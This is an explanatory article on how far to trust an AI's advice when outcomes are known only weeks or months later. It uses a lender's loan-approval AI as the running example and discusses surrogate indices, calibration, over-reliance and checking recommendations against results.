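# How far to trust an AI's advice when the outcomes arrive weeks or months later

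## Trusting an AI before its results are known

When a lender, a clinic or a fraud team acts on an AI's recommendation, weeks or months can pass before anyone knows whether it was right. For example, an applicant asks a lender for $5,000 on March 2. An AI system estimates a 6% risk of default and recommends approval. The loan officer, who makes the final decision, reads the file and approves the loan. The borrower makes every monthly payment from April through August, then loses a job and pays nothing from September on. On December 1, nine months after the recommendation, the debt is more than 90 days overdue and the lender records a default.

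The approval looked like a good decision until the borrower defaulted in September, but the default does not prove that it was a bad one. If the true risk was 6%, about six in every hundred similar borrowers will default. Only a large number of such loans, followed to the end, can show whether the AI's estimate was accurate. Meanwhile, the lender keeps using the AI, and its officers have to decide every day how much weight to give its advice.

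### The wait for an outcome

The *outcome*, which machine-learning researchers also call the ground truth or the label, is the result that shows whether a recommendation was right. For a lender, it is default or repayment. *Outcome delay* is the time between a decision and the moment someone learns its outcome. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term *blind period* for the time in which decisions go ahead while their outcomes are still unknown. For a business that decides every day, the blind period never ends, because some decisions are always awaiting their outcomes. A lender that receives 1,000 applications a month for nine-month loans will decide on about 9,000 of them before the loans made on any one day reach full term.

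Payment fraud has some of the shorter delays. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured them at Ant International, a payments company, using chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a dispute) on payments made in April and May 2026. Of the chargebacks recorded by October 26, 64% had arrived within 30 days, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120. A fraud team that stopped counting after 30 days would therefore miss more than a third of them. The true shares are probably a little lower, since the total excludes chargebacks that arrived after October 26.

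Credit outcomes take longer, partly because of how default is defined. Under the Basel Framework, the international rules on bank capital that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, a borrower is in default once a material debt is more than 90 days past due, or once the bank considers full repayment unlikely. National supervisors may extend the 90 days to as many as 180 for some retail loans. A borrower who never makes a payment can therefore take four months or more to count as in default on lateness alone. Credit scores cover a longer period. According to VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?*, scores from the credit bureaus predict whether a person will fall 90 days or more behind on any debt within 24 months. A Federal Reserve study of credit scoring used 18 months, so a nine-month wait is short by these standards.

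In medicine, outcomes can take years to arrive. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI support for reading mammograms, 105,934 women entered between April 2021 and December 2022. In 2023 the trial's researchers reported that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and a further analysis found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, as ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* recounts. But a screening program exists to catch cancers before they surface on their own. The direct test is therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years after the last one. In January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman entered, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval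 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's test, which was to rule out that AI support was more than 20% worse, but it does not establish that AI support was better.

In lending and fraud, bad outcomes also tend to become known before good ones. A default can show up in month five, while a sound loan is only certain to be sound when the nine months are over. Until then, the absence of a default does not show that the loan is sound. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports on 20 accounts drawn at random from 385 that its method had flagged as suspicious but that had no fraud label. On the day of the flag, a strict evaluator would have counted all 20 as false alarms. A check about 15 months later found that the platform had deactivated all of them.

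### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust and reliance are different, but people who study AI advice have often confused them. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the advice. A loan officer with forty files on her desk may follow an AI she doubts because she has no time to do anything else. Another may think highly of the AI but override it because company policy requires him to. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing decisions, and Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues argue in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) that a study that records only behavior has not measured trust. Getting reliance right matters more to the lender,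 because it makes or loses money on its officers' decisions.

An officer can follow the AI or override it, and the AI can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The names below come from an experiment on used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The officer followed it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) |
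| The officer overrode it | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

*Over-reliance* is following advice the officer should have rejected, and *under-reliance* is rejecting advice the officer should have followed. Both are old problems. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and how paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

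*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out a weakness in the table. If the officer already meant to approve before seeing the AI's advice, her agreement with it isn't evidence that she relied on it. To distinguish reliance from agreement, someone has to record her own judgment first. In 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), participants made their own decision before they saw the advice. A lender that prints the AI's recommendation at the top of each file has no record of officers' initial judgments, so it can only count how often their final decisions matched the AI's recommendations.

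The word *calibration* has two meanings here, and it helps to keep them well apart.

An AI is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of all the loans to which it assigns a 6% risk, about 6% should default. Calibration alone doesn't make an AI useful, however. If 8% of all applicants would default, a system that gives every applicant 8% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a lender choose between them. Calibrated probabilities are still very useful while outcomes are pending, because they allow an estimate of the results: 500 open loans at 6% each should produce about 30 defaults. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use this idea to monitor a model. They count each pending case by the model's calibrated probabilities until its real outcome arrives, and they show that the bias of the interim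 estimate depends on how far off those probabilities are. But checking the probabilities requires outcomes, and drift (a change over time in the cases or in how they relate to outcomes) can make the probabilities inaccurate in the meantime.

A person's reliance on an AI is calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right. Lee and See wrote about trust rather than reliance, and called trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. Matching the overall rate is not enough for good reliance, which requires telling right advice from wrong in each case. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an officer follows it in 90 and picks the ten overrides at random. She will override about nine right recommendations and one wrong one, and follow the other nine wrong ones. She will therefore make about 18 mistakes, while a colleague who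 follows every recommendation will make ten.

Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. An AI may state 4% for loans that default at a rate of 8%, and an officer who has learned to double its figures can still use it sensibly. An officer may also ignore a perfectly calibrated AI. Both kinds face the same obstacle. Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrating trust requires access to something that can judge whether the AI's output was correct. The lender lacks this during the blind period, so it knows which row of the table a decision belongs in but not which column.

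### A lender with 1,000 applications

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, and its AI advises approving 700 and declining 300. The officers mostly follow the AI's advice, but they decline 60 of the 700 and approve 60 of the 300.

| The AI's advice | The officer's decision | Applications | Will the lender see an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 640 | Yes |
| Approve | Decline | 60 | No |
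| Decline | Approve | 60 | Yes |
| Decline | Decline | 240 | No |

The lender makes 700 loans, 640 that the AI recommended and 60 that officers approved against its advice. If the lender had followed the AI every time, it would also have made 700 loans, and 640 of them would have been the same. Whether the officers improved on the AI therefore depends on two groups of 60 people, those they approved against the AI's advice and those they rejected against it. The lender will learn how the first group repaid, but never how the second group would have repaid, because they didn't get loans.

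Lending pays if the risk of default is below 10%. Banks choose such cut-offs to suit their own appetite for risk, as the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) notes, and the figure follows from what a good loan earns and a bad one costs. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $900, then a loan with default risk *p* brings in on average

100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p* = 100 − 1,000 × *p* dollars,

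which is zero when *p* is 10%. At a risk of 6% the lender gains $40 per loan on average, and at 15% it loses $50. This also fixes what it means for the AI to be right. For one borrower, advice to approve turns out right if the borrower repays. For a group of borrowers, it was right if fewer than 10% of them default. The two can disagree, as they may in the case of the $5,000 loan, where a sensible approval at 6% could still end in default.

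The outcome in the example is default within nine months. The lender also has a *proxy*, an early measure that it uses in place of the outcome. Here the proxy is whether the borrower misses a payment within the first 60 days. Users of a proxy have to establish from past cases whether it is a suitable substitute. The borrower at the start of this section paid on time for 60 days and defaulted anyway, so a lender using the proxy would have counted that loan as a success. Other borrowers will miss an early payment through carelessness, catch up and repay in full.

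The lender therefore learns in stages. On the day of the decisions, it can calculate that officers followed the AI in 880 of 1,000 cases, or 88%. It can easily report this figure but can't tell from it whether the 120 overrides were wise. After 60 days the lender knows which of the 700 borrowers have missed a payment, and after nine months it knows which have defaulted. It still knows no more about the 300 people it turned down than it did at the start.

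### Four positions

The lender can handle the delay before defaults are known in four ways. It can choose a proxy that tracks defaults closely and change how far officers follow the AI as soon as that proxy moves. It can wait until a cohort, meaning the decisions of one period, has complete outcomes, and then match every old recommendation with its result, which is called a *true-up*. It can judge a decision by how well people made it with what they could know at the time, for instance through near-term checks of the assumptions and the quality of the evidence. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests such checks for executives whose results come late. Finally, the lender can keep a fast score from proxies and a slow score from outcomes, and use the slow one to correct the fast one. This can be described as *dual-track calibration*, although the term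 has no settled definition in the literature.

Much of the disagreement turns on facts, and in particular on four questions:

1. Do early signals stay reliable once the AI changes the decisions? A link between missed payments and defaults that held under the old lending rules may not hold for the borrowers whom the AI selects, and anyone who acts on proxies is betting that it does.
2. Can people notice a failing AI before outcomes arrive? If they can, waiting nine months means making bad loans that the lender could have avoided. If they cannot, a reassuring fast score may be worse than none.
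3. Do outcomes reveal what the other decision would have led to? The case for true-up is weaker if the results of 700 loans cannot show what would have happened with the other 300 applicants.
4. Do people adjust their reliance when feedback is late or missing, as it may well be when they act on an AI's financial advice, an example that *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives? If officers go on following the AI at the same rate whatever the scores show, better measurement will not help until the lender changes the rules they work under.

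## The case for acting on early signals

People who favor acting on early signals start from the cost of waiting. Suppose the lender's AI has drifted, and 15% of the loans it recommends now default. The lender loses an average of $50 per loan, or $35,000 on a month's 700 loans. If it keeps making these loans for the nine months it takes the first bad cohort to mature, it will lose about $315,000. If a jump in missed payments prompts it to act after two months, it will lose about $70,000.

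Waiting also keeps people from learning. An officer who starts overriding the AI wrongly in March has no reason to stop before December, and by then she will have decided hundreds more applications. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, where they argue that a company choosing which customers should get an offer may be unable to improve its choices for years if it waits for the final result. A good proxy, checked against past outcomes, could let the lender's officers correct their reliance within about two months, and people in settings with faster signals could do so within days. Defenders of this approach accept that the forecast will sometimes be wrong, but argue that a roughly right forecast now usually does more good than an exact answer after hundreds of further decisions.

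### How a surrogate index works

The best-developed version of this idea is the *surrogate index*, a forecast of the late outcome based on one or more proxies. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a drug, a training program or, for the lender, a new version of its AI. The method uses two sets of data. The older set records the proxies and final outcomes of past cases. The newer set comes from an experiment in which only some people got the treatment, and it contains everyone's proxies but not yet their outcomes.

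1. In the older data, estimate the average outcome for each combination of proxies and background characteristics. In symbols, μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], where *Y* is the outcome, *S* stands for the proxies and *X* for what was known about people before the treatment. This function μ is the surrogate index.
2. Give each person in the experiment the forecast μ(*S*, *X*) that goes with their own proxies and characteristics.
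3. Subtract the average forecast for the untreated group (*W* = 0) from the average for the treated group (*W* = 1). If chance decided who got the treatment, the estimated effect is E[μ(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 1] − E[μ(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 0].

The lender can do the first two steps by hand. Among its past borrowers, 40% of those who missed a payment in the first 60 days went on to default, and so did 3% of the others. Of its 700 current borrowers, 38 have missed one. It should therefore expect

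38 × 0.40 + 662 × 0.03 = 15.2 + 19.9 = 35.1 defaults,

or 5.0% of its loans. More than half of those defaults would come from borrowers who paid on time for the first 60 days, so the proxy is a poor guide to any one loan. It still supports a decision about the whole group. The forecast is half the break-even rate of 10%, and borrowers with a clean early record would have to default at more than 8%, instead of 3%, before the loans lost money.

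The third step is for comparisons. Suppose the lender picks 2,000 applications and randomly sends half to the old version of its AI and half to a new one. Officers approve 700 in each group. After 60 days, 58 borrowers in the old version's group have missed a payment, against 38 in the new version's. The forecast is 58 × 0.40 + 642 × 0.03 = 42.5 defaults (6.1%) for the old version and 38 × 0.40 + 662 × 0.03 = 35.1 (5.0%) for the new one, so the new version appears to cut defaults by 1.1 percentage points. A quicker way to compare them is to use the difference in missed payments. Each missed payment adds 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37 to the expected number of defaults, so 20 fewer should mean 7.4 fewer defaults. Athey and colleagues note that this shortcut works for any linear index, by multiplying the treatment's effect on each proxy by that proxy's weight in the older data and adding up the results.

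If the forecast is valid, it can be more precise than the actual outcome. With 700 loans in each group, the difference in actual default rates would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1.2 percentage points, which is too large for the lender to detect an improvement of 1.1 points. The difference in forecasts has a standard error of about 0.5 points, provided the lender knows the 40% and 3% figures from a large number of past loans. The forecast varies less because it leaves out the luck borrowers have after the first 60 days.

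Athey and colleagues found a similar benefit when they tried the method on GAIN, a program that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in the late 1980s had put 4,405 people in Riverside into the program and 1,040 into a comparison group, and researchers followed both groups for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the later results from Riverside and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. Using the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments as proxies, they came close to the true nine-year effect on employment, a rise of 6.4 percentage points, and their standard error was 35% smaller. However, they could tell that six quarters were enough only because they could compare their estimate with the true effect. An official in 1990 would not have known whether to stop after two quarters, six or twelve. Athey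 and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of proxies that have worked for similar programs, but this would help the official only after several programs had run their course.

### The three assumptions

The surrogate index gives the true effect if three assumptions hold.

*Unconfounded treatment* means that, among people with the same background characteristics, nothing related to their likely outcomes influenced who got the treatment. Assigning the treatment by coin flip guarantees this. A lender that tests the new AI in its most prosperous branches violates the assumption unless its data include whatever makes those branches different.

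*Surrogacy*, a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, means that learning whether a person got the treatment would not change the forecast if you already knew their proxies and characteristics. In the loan example, borrowers who missed an early payment must default at the same rate whichever version of the AI assessed them, and so must borrowers who paid on time. Small departures from this condition can matter a great deal. Suppose the new version tends to approve people whose troubles start late, so that its borrowers default at a rate of 41% instead of 40% if they missed an early payment, and 4% instead of 3% if they paid on time. Their overall default rate is then 6.0%, which removes almost all of the improvement on the old version's 6.1%. Data from the first 60 days would not have revealed this.

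*Comparability* means that the proxies and the outcome are related in the same way in the older data and in the experiment. Suppose a recession raises the two default rates to 50% and 5%. The new version's borrowers will then default at 7.4% instead of the forecast 5.0%. The new version's advantage changes less, from the forecast 1.1 points to 1.3. Athey and colleagues derive a general rule that when a treatment has little effect on the proxies, a failure of comparability does little harm to the estimated effect. But a lender also has to know whether its default rate is below 10%, and a recession can make that forecast badly wrong.

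Athey and colleagues also prove that the two sets of data can never contradict the three assumptions, because neither set records both treatment and outcome for the same person. People have to defend the assumptions by argument or wait for some outcomes. One common reason the assumptions fail is a hidden cause that affects both proxy and outcome. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, give the example of job training, where a participant's motivation may affect both early employment and later earnings. They show how to correct for such causes with extra measurements, such as test scores from before the training. Their method still fails if the treatment affects the outcome other than through the proxies.

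### Predicting cases and predicting effects

A hidden cause can make a proxy very good at identifying risky borrowers but useless for choosing between policies. In the loan example, the *case-level* correlation is strong, meaning that borrowers who miss an early payment are much more likely to default. To judge a policy change, the lender needs an *effect-level* correlation, meaning that changes that reduce missed payments also tend to reduce defaults.

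Suppose the fall from 58 missed payments to 38 came from text-message reminders rather than a new AI. The 20 borrowers who paid because of a reminder had only forgotten, and would have repaid in full anyway. The 23 defaults that the lender expected among the original 58 will still happen, but now among 38 people, so the default rate for borrowers who miss a payment rises from 40% to 61%. A lender that still uses 40% will wrongly forecast a fall in defaults from 23 to about 15.

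*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at streaming services. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. A company that treated this correlation as purely causal would overestimate how many subscribers it could keep by getting people to watch more. In extreme cases the proxy improves while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

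In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food delivery company. They tested whether one equation could link early and late values for both the average outcome in the untreated groups and the effects of the treatments. It could not (*p* = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵). Once they knew a treatment's early effects, the untreated group's early outcomes added no detectable information about the treatment's late effect (*p* = 0.36).

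They therefore predicted late effects directly from early ones. For each new experiment, they found past experiments whose effects had developed similarly and used these to forecast the effect on day 55 from the effects on days 6 to 19. They trained the method on 50 to 140 experiments and tested it on the next 50. Its errors were smaller than those of a method that forecast the treated and untreated groups' outcomes separately. They had only daily averages for each group, so they could not test it against a surrogate index that uses individual records.

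### How shared luck distorts the comparison

Predicting late effects from early ones can also mislead, because both estimates come from the same people and so share some of the same chance error. If one group happens to contain more careful borrowers, it will have fewer missed payments and fewer defaults, even if the treatment did nothing. A plot of late effects against early effects will then show a relationship that is partly or wholly due to chance.

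The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let β be the true link, the number of defaults that a change prevents for each missed payment it prevents. Let *V* be the variance of the true early effects across experiments, *D* the variance of the proxy across people, *C* the covariance of proxy and outcome across people, and *n* the number of people in each group. With a great many experiments, a regression of estimated late effects on estimated early effects gives

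slope = (β*V* + 2*C*/*n*) / (*V* + 2*D*/*n*).

Running more experiments does not help, because the two terms with *n* shrink only when each experiment gets larger. If no treatment has any effect, *V* is zero and the slope is *C*/*D*, which is the case-level link, 0.37 in the loan example. A lender testing whether the case-level link also holds for effects would therefore see it in the noise alone. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing this by shuffling the records of who got which treatment. Every true effect is then zero, but the estimated effects will still be strongly related.

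Real experiments usually fall in between. Suppose each has 700 loans per group, 8% of borrowers miss an early payment, the true early effects have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and β is only 0.10. The regression gives a slope of 0.28. A lender relying on that slope would expect 20 fewer missed payments to prevent almost six defaults, when they would prevent two.

The cure is to split each experiment. Bibaut and colleagues divide its participants at random into two or more parts, here *A* and *B*. The true effect is the same in both parts, but the luck is separate. For each experiment, multiply the early effect in *A* by the late effect in *B*, and add up these products over all experiments. Then do the same with the early effect in *A* and the early effect in *B*, and divide the first sum by the second:

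estimate of β = Σ(early*A* × late*B*) / Σ(early*A* × early*B*).

Because the errors in *A* are unrelated to those in *B*, they average out of both sums as the experiments accumulate, leaving β. The lender needs the split in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Regressing the late effects from one part on the early effects from the other splits only the top, which would remove the shared luck but let the errors in the early effects pull the slope down to about 0.02. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) traces the whole problem to the fact that the product of two averages is right on average when they come from different people, but too large on average by 1/*n* times the covariance of the two quantities when they come from the same *n* people.

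In the theoretical part of their DoorDash study, Hartog and colleagues assume that experiments are large enough for chance errors not to matter. In their test, they scored each forecast against a late effect measured on the same users, so any luck that lasted from day 19 to day 55 would have counted as accuracy. This may make little difference with as many customers as DoorDash has, but it would make a large difference with 700 loans per group.

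### What companies found when they waited

Several companies have compared decisions based on early results with the decisions they would have made later. The largest comparison, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), covers 200 Netflix tests of the algorithms that personalize what members see, with 1,098 treatment groups in total. For each group, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to forecast the effect over 63 days, then checked whether the forecast and the measured effect led to the same verdict: a significant benefit, a significant harm, or neither. The verdicts matched in about 95% of cases. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the forecast, 79% showed a significant benefit over the full 63 days and none showed a significant harm. The forecast identified 65% of the changes that showed a significant benefit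 over that period.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the changes had no significant effect over 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. No significant effect was forecast for about 86.5% of the groups, compared with the 79% that actually had none, so the forecasts and results must differ in at least 7.5% of cases and can't agree in more than 92.5%. The outcome was also a daily average over all 63 days, so the 14 days of data used for the forecast were already more than a fifth of what it had to predict.

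The 65% is more useful because it shows that Netflix would have missed about a third of its good ideas by deciding early. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for this by running 53% more tests, and that shortening tests from two months to two weeks would make room for up to four times as many. Shorter tests are then clearly better, as long as extra tests cost little and there are enough good ideas to test.

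Yang and colleagues estimated how much revenue the errors cost. In August 2018 *The Boston Globe* gave 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers a discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The researchers used six months of payments and reading habits to forecast long-term revenue, and from that forecast derived a rule for choosing which subscribers should get such an offer. Once they had 18 months of actual revenue, they derived a second rule from it. The rule from early signals earned $8 less per subscriber than the second, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, and the two rules made the same choice for 72% of subscribers.

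That is encouraging, but the interval is wide. A loss of $24 would be serious compared with the forecast gain of $40 per subscriber over three years. The researchers' estimate that the *Globe* gained $4–5 million from this and a second experiment also relies largely on the same kind of forecast.

In the study, one month of data was too little because the discount ran for eight weeks, so nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price. Rules that aimed for the highest revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts. A discount reduces revenue at once and pays off only if the subscriber stays, so someone has to turn early revenue into a forecast before using it to judge the discount.

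Yang and colleagues also show that a rule can choose the right action even when the forecast is wrong. To choose the better action for each subscriber, the company needs only the correct sign of the effect, not its exact size. Similarly, a lender deciding whether to approve a group of applicants can tolerate errors in the forecast when it is far from 10%, but not when it is close.

The direction of an effect seems fairly stable over time. Sigerson and colleagues base their conclusions on a one-day workshop in 2026 with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run. Their public evidence includes a report from Microsoft, whose researchers could not find one experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The size of an effect is less stable.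 Notification badges at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. On Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year.

The experts named three exceptions where reversals are more common:

- changes to the signals a platform uses to judge the quality or relevance of content
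- heavy pressure on game players to spend money, which raises revenue until they leave
- some pricing experiments, in which early results are misleading because customers book at different lengths of time before they travel

Facebook provides an example of the first. It switched off several quality rules for a random group of users, including those that limited clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Like the game players, they responded at once to what they were shown and only slowly to its quality. Lending can work the same way. A lender that follows an AI's advice to loosen approvals collects more interest this quarter but has more defaults next year.

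Workshop participants favored simple methods. They said that the early value of the outcome itself, which they call an autosurrogate, was often hard to beat, and that managers lose trust in a forecast when no one can explain why it moved. They mostly judged proxies by whether early and late decisions agreed, which is an easier test than getting the size of the effect right. They also agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments, which should test the same kind of change. An index built from experiments on notifications may mislead when the change is to a ranking algorithm.

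All this is expert opinion, and the organizers had drafted the propositions before the meeting. The participants said that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce. They also said that companies usually stop an obviously bad change early, so their long experiments include few such changes. As a result, companies know less about how well a proxy tracks harm than about how well it tracks success, which matters for anyone who wants early warning of a failing AI.

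### From product changes to AI advice

Netflix, the *Globe* and the workshop participants all studied changes to products and measured how customers responded, by watching, subscribing or paying. None of them tested whether a proxy can show that an AI's recommendation to a loan officer or a doctor was right. Sigerson and colleagues come closest, but they only remark that a similar problem may exist for chatbots when a company adjusts the model or its standing instructions. The arithmetic and assumptions of the surrogate index apply unchanged to AI advice, but the 95% figure from Netflix does not.

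Many outcomes that matter for AI advice can't be partly observed early. Netflix could use two weeks of viewing to forecast two months, but a loan default happens once and, under the usual definition, can't happen in the first 60 days, so the lender has to forecast it from something else. The workshop participants listed rare, one-time events among the cases where autosurrogates (early measurements of the outcome itself) do badly. Fraud teams are in a better position. Most chargebacks at Ant International arrive within 30 days, so a team there could scale up the early count to estimate the total.

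The number of experiments also differs. Netflix had 200 and DoorDash had 196, but a lender may change its AI only twice a year. It cannot estimate an effect-level link from two or three comparisons, but it can still learn something from them, and the workshop participants thought that even a few long experiments were worth running. The lender could keep the old and new versions running side by side, on applications that it divides at random, until the loans mature. If the version with fewer missed payments also has fewer defaults, the proxy has passed one test. If not, the lender has found out before basing years of decisions on the proxy.

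Early signals can also help with the narrower question of when to rely on the AI, though the choice of past data is critical here. Suppose that 8 of the 38 missed payments came from the 60 applicants whom officers approved against the AI's advice. With the usual rates, the forecast for this group is 8 × 0.40 + 52 × 0.03 = 4.8 defaults, or 7.9%, compared with 4.7% for the 640 loans that the AI recommended. The AI was right that the 60 were riskier, but at 7.9% they still earn the lender about $21 each, so after two months the officers would have good reason to keep overriding it.

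But the 3% and the 40% describe past borrowers in general, and the AI had marked these 60 as poor risks. The surrogate index allows for this through the background characteristics *X*, which can include the AI's risk estimate. If past borrowers with similarly high estimates defaulted 50% of the time after a missed payment and 8% of the time otherwise, the forecast becomes 8 × 0.50 + 52 × 0.08 = 8.2 defaults, or 13.6%, and a loss of about $36 per loan. The same eight missed payments now suggest that the officers were wrong to overrule the AI. To choose between the forecasts, the lender needs records of past borrowers whom it would normally have refused, and it may have very few. It has no proxy at all for the 60 applicants whom officers turned down against the AI's advice.

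## The case for waiting and checking recommendations against results

After 60 days, the lender had two forecasts of the default rate among the 60 applicants whom officers had approved against the AI's advice. One was 7.9% and the other 13.6%, and the lender breaks even at 10%. Seven months later, the loans had reached full term and 9 of the 60 borrowers, or 15%, had defaulted. If the true risk had been 7.9%, nine or more defaults would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. The full-term results therefore gave the lender a reason, unavailable from the early data alone, to prefer the 13.6% forecast.

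People who favor waiting argue that an early signal is useful only to the extent that it predicts the outcome, and that only outcomes can show how well it does. The text-message reminders, for example, cut missed payments without preventing any defaults. A lender that sent them every month and kept using its old 40% figure would expect about 35 defaults from each month's loans and get about 42. Its accounts would show the losses, but nobody would know which forecasts were wrong unless someone matched the forecasts to the losses. After two years the lender would have had about 178 more defaults than it expected. Each default turns a $100 gain into a $900 loss, so the error would have cost about $178,000.

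Bank supervisors have asked for this kind of check for years. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, at intervals that match the period the model forecasts. It called validation an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it but keeps the comparison, and says that it also helps evaluate any expert judgment a model depends on. But the new guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI. It also drops the detailed discussion of override analysis and early warning metrics, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so it gives banks little help in judging whether their officers override models well.

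### What to record on the day

A true-up starts on the day of the decision. The lender can't reliably reconstruct the details later, partly because people who know how a loan ended tend to misremember what they first thought of it. For the $5,000 loan, the record might look like this:

| What the lender records | Entry | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Application number | 20417 | Matches the decision with its outcome |
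| Application data | A copy from March 2 | Lets the lender test other versions of the AI on the same case |
| Model version | 3.2 | Keeps the results of different versions apart |
| AI's recommendation | Approve | Separates following from overriding |
| Stated probability of default | 6% | Allows a check of the AI's calibration |
| Officer's first judgment | Approve | Separates reliance from agreement |
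| Final decision | Approve | Determines whether there will be an outcome |
| Date the outcome is due | December 1 | Tells the lender when to count the loan as repaid |

The entry lenders are most likely to lack is the officer's first judgment, which affects the scores a great deal. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight combinations in which the first judgment, the advice, and the final decision can each be right or wrong. Ten of the 22 studies they reviewed use an older method that ignores the first judgment and so can mistake agreement for reliance. Another ten use a 2023 method that counts only cases where the first judgment and the advice differed.

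Suppose officers had first meant to decline 40 of the 640 applicants they approved on the AI's advice, and 6 of those 40 defaulted. The AI's advice would have led officers to make a group of loans that lost money, with a default rate of 15%. Without a record of the officers' first judgments, the lender would see only the default rate for all 640 loans, an acceptable 5%.

### Matching decisions with outcomes

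When an outcome arrives, the lender uses the application number to add it to the original record. Software can do this automatically. Arize's *What Are Delayed (Latent) Actuals*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, describes a program that runs once a day and matches outcomes with predictions from the previous 14 days, though customers can ask for a longer period. With the standard setting, a lender would match no loan defaults, and a fraud team would fail to match most of its chargebacks.

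A second problem is that recorded outcomes can change. If an Arize customer records a payment as fraud and later corrects it to legitimate, only the correction remains. The final score will be right, but nobody can see what the team believed before the correction. A lender that wants to know how much its early scores tend to change should keep both entries, with their dates.

The lender also has to decide when to start counting. Arize calculates performance only on predictions that have outcomes, which skews the result when bad outcomes arrive first. Suppose 25 of the 700 loans have defaulted by month five and none has reached full term. Among loans with a known outcome, the default rate is 100%. If the lender treats all the others as repaid, the rate is 3.6%, which is too low. The simplest solution is to wait for the due date and then score the whole cohort at once.

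### Scoring the 700 loans

At the end of nine months, the lender has these results:

| | Loans | AI's average forecast | Defaults | 95% interval for the default rate | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved on the AI's advice | 640 | 4% | 32 (5%) | 3.6% to 7.0% | +$32,000 |
| Approved against its advice | 60 | 20% | 9 (15%) | 8% to 26% | −$3,000 |

The usual overall measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

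Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²,

where *N* is the number of loans, *p* is the stated probability of default, and *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Lower is better. The $5,000 loan, with a forecast of 6%, adds (0.06 − 1)² = 0.88 to the sum because it defaulted. It would have added only 0.004 if the borrower had repaid.

Assuming the AI gave each loan its group's average forecast, its Brier score for all 700 loans is 0.0547. A system that gave every borrower the overall default rate of 5.9% would score 0.0551. The scores are almost equal even though the AI separated a group that defaulted at 5% from one that defaulted at 15%, because most of the score comes from luck that no forecast could remove. If the AI had said 5% instead of 4% for the 640 loans, the score for those loans would have improved by just 0.0001. The Brier score is therefore good for comparing two versions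 of an AI on the same loans, but it would be a poor alarm for the lender.

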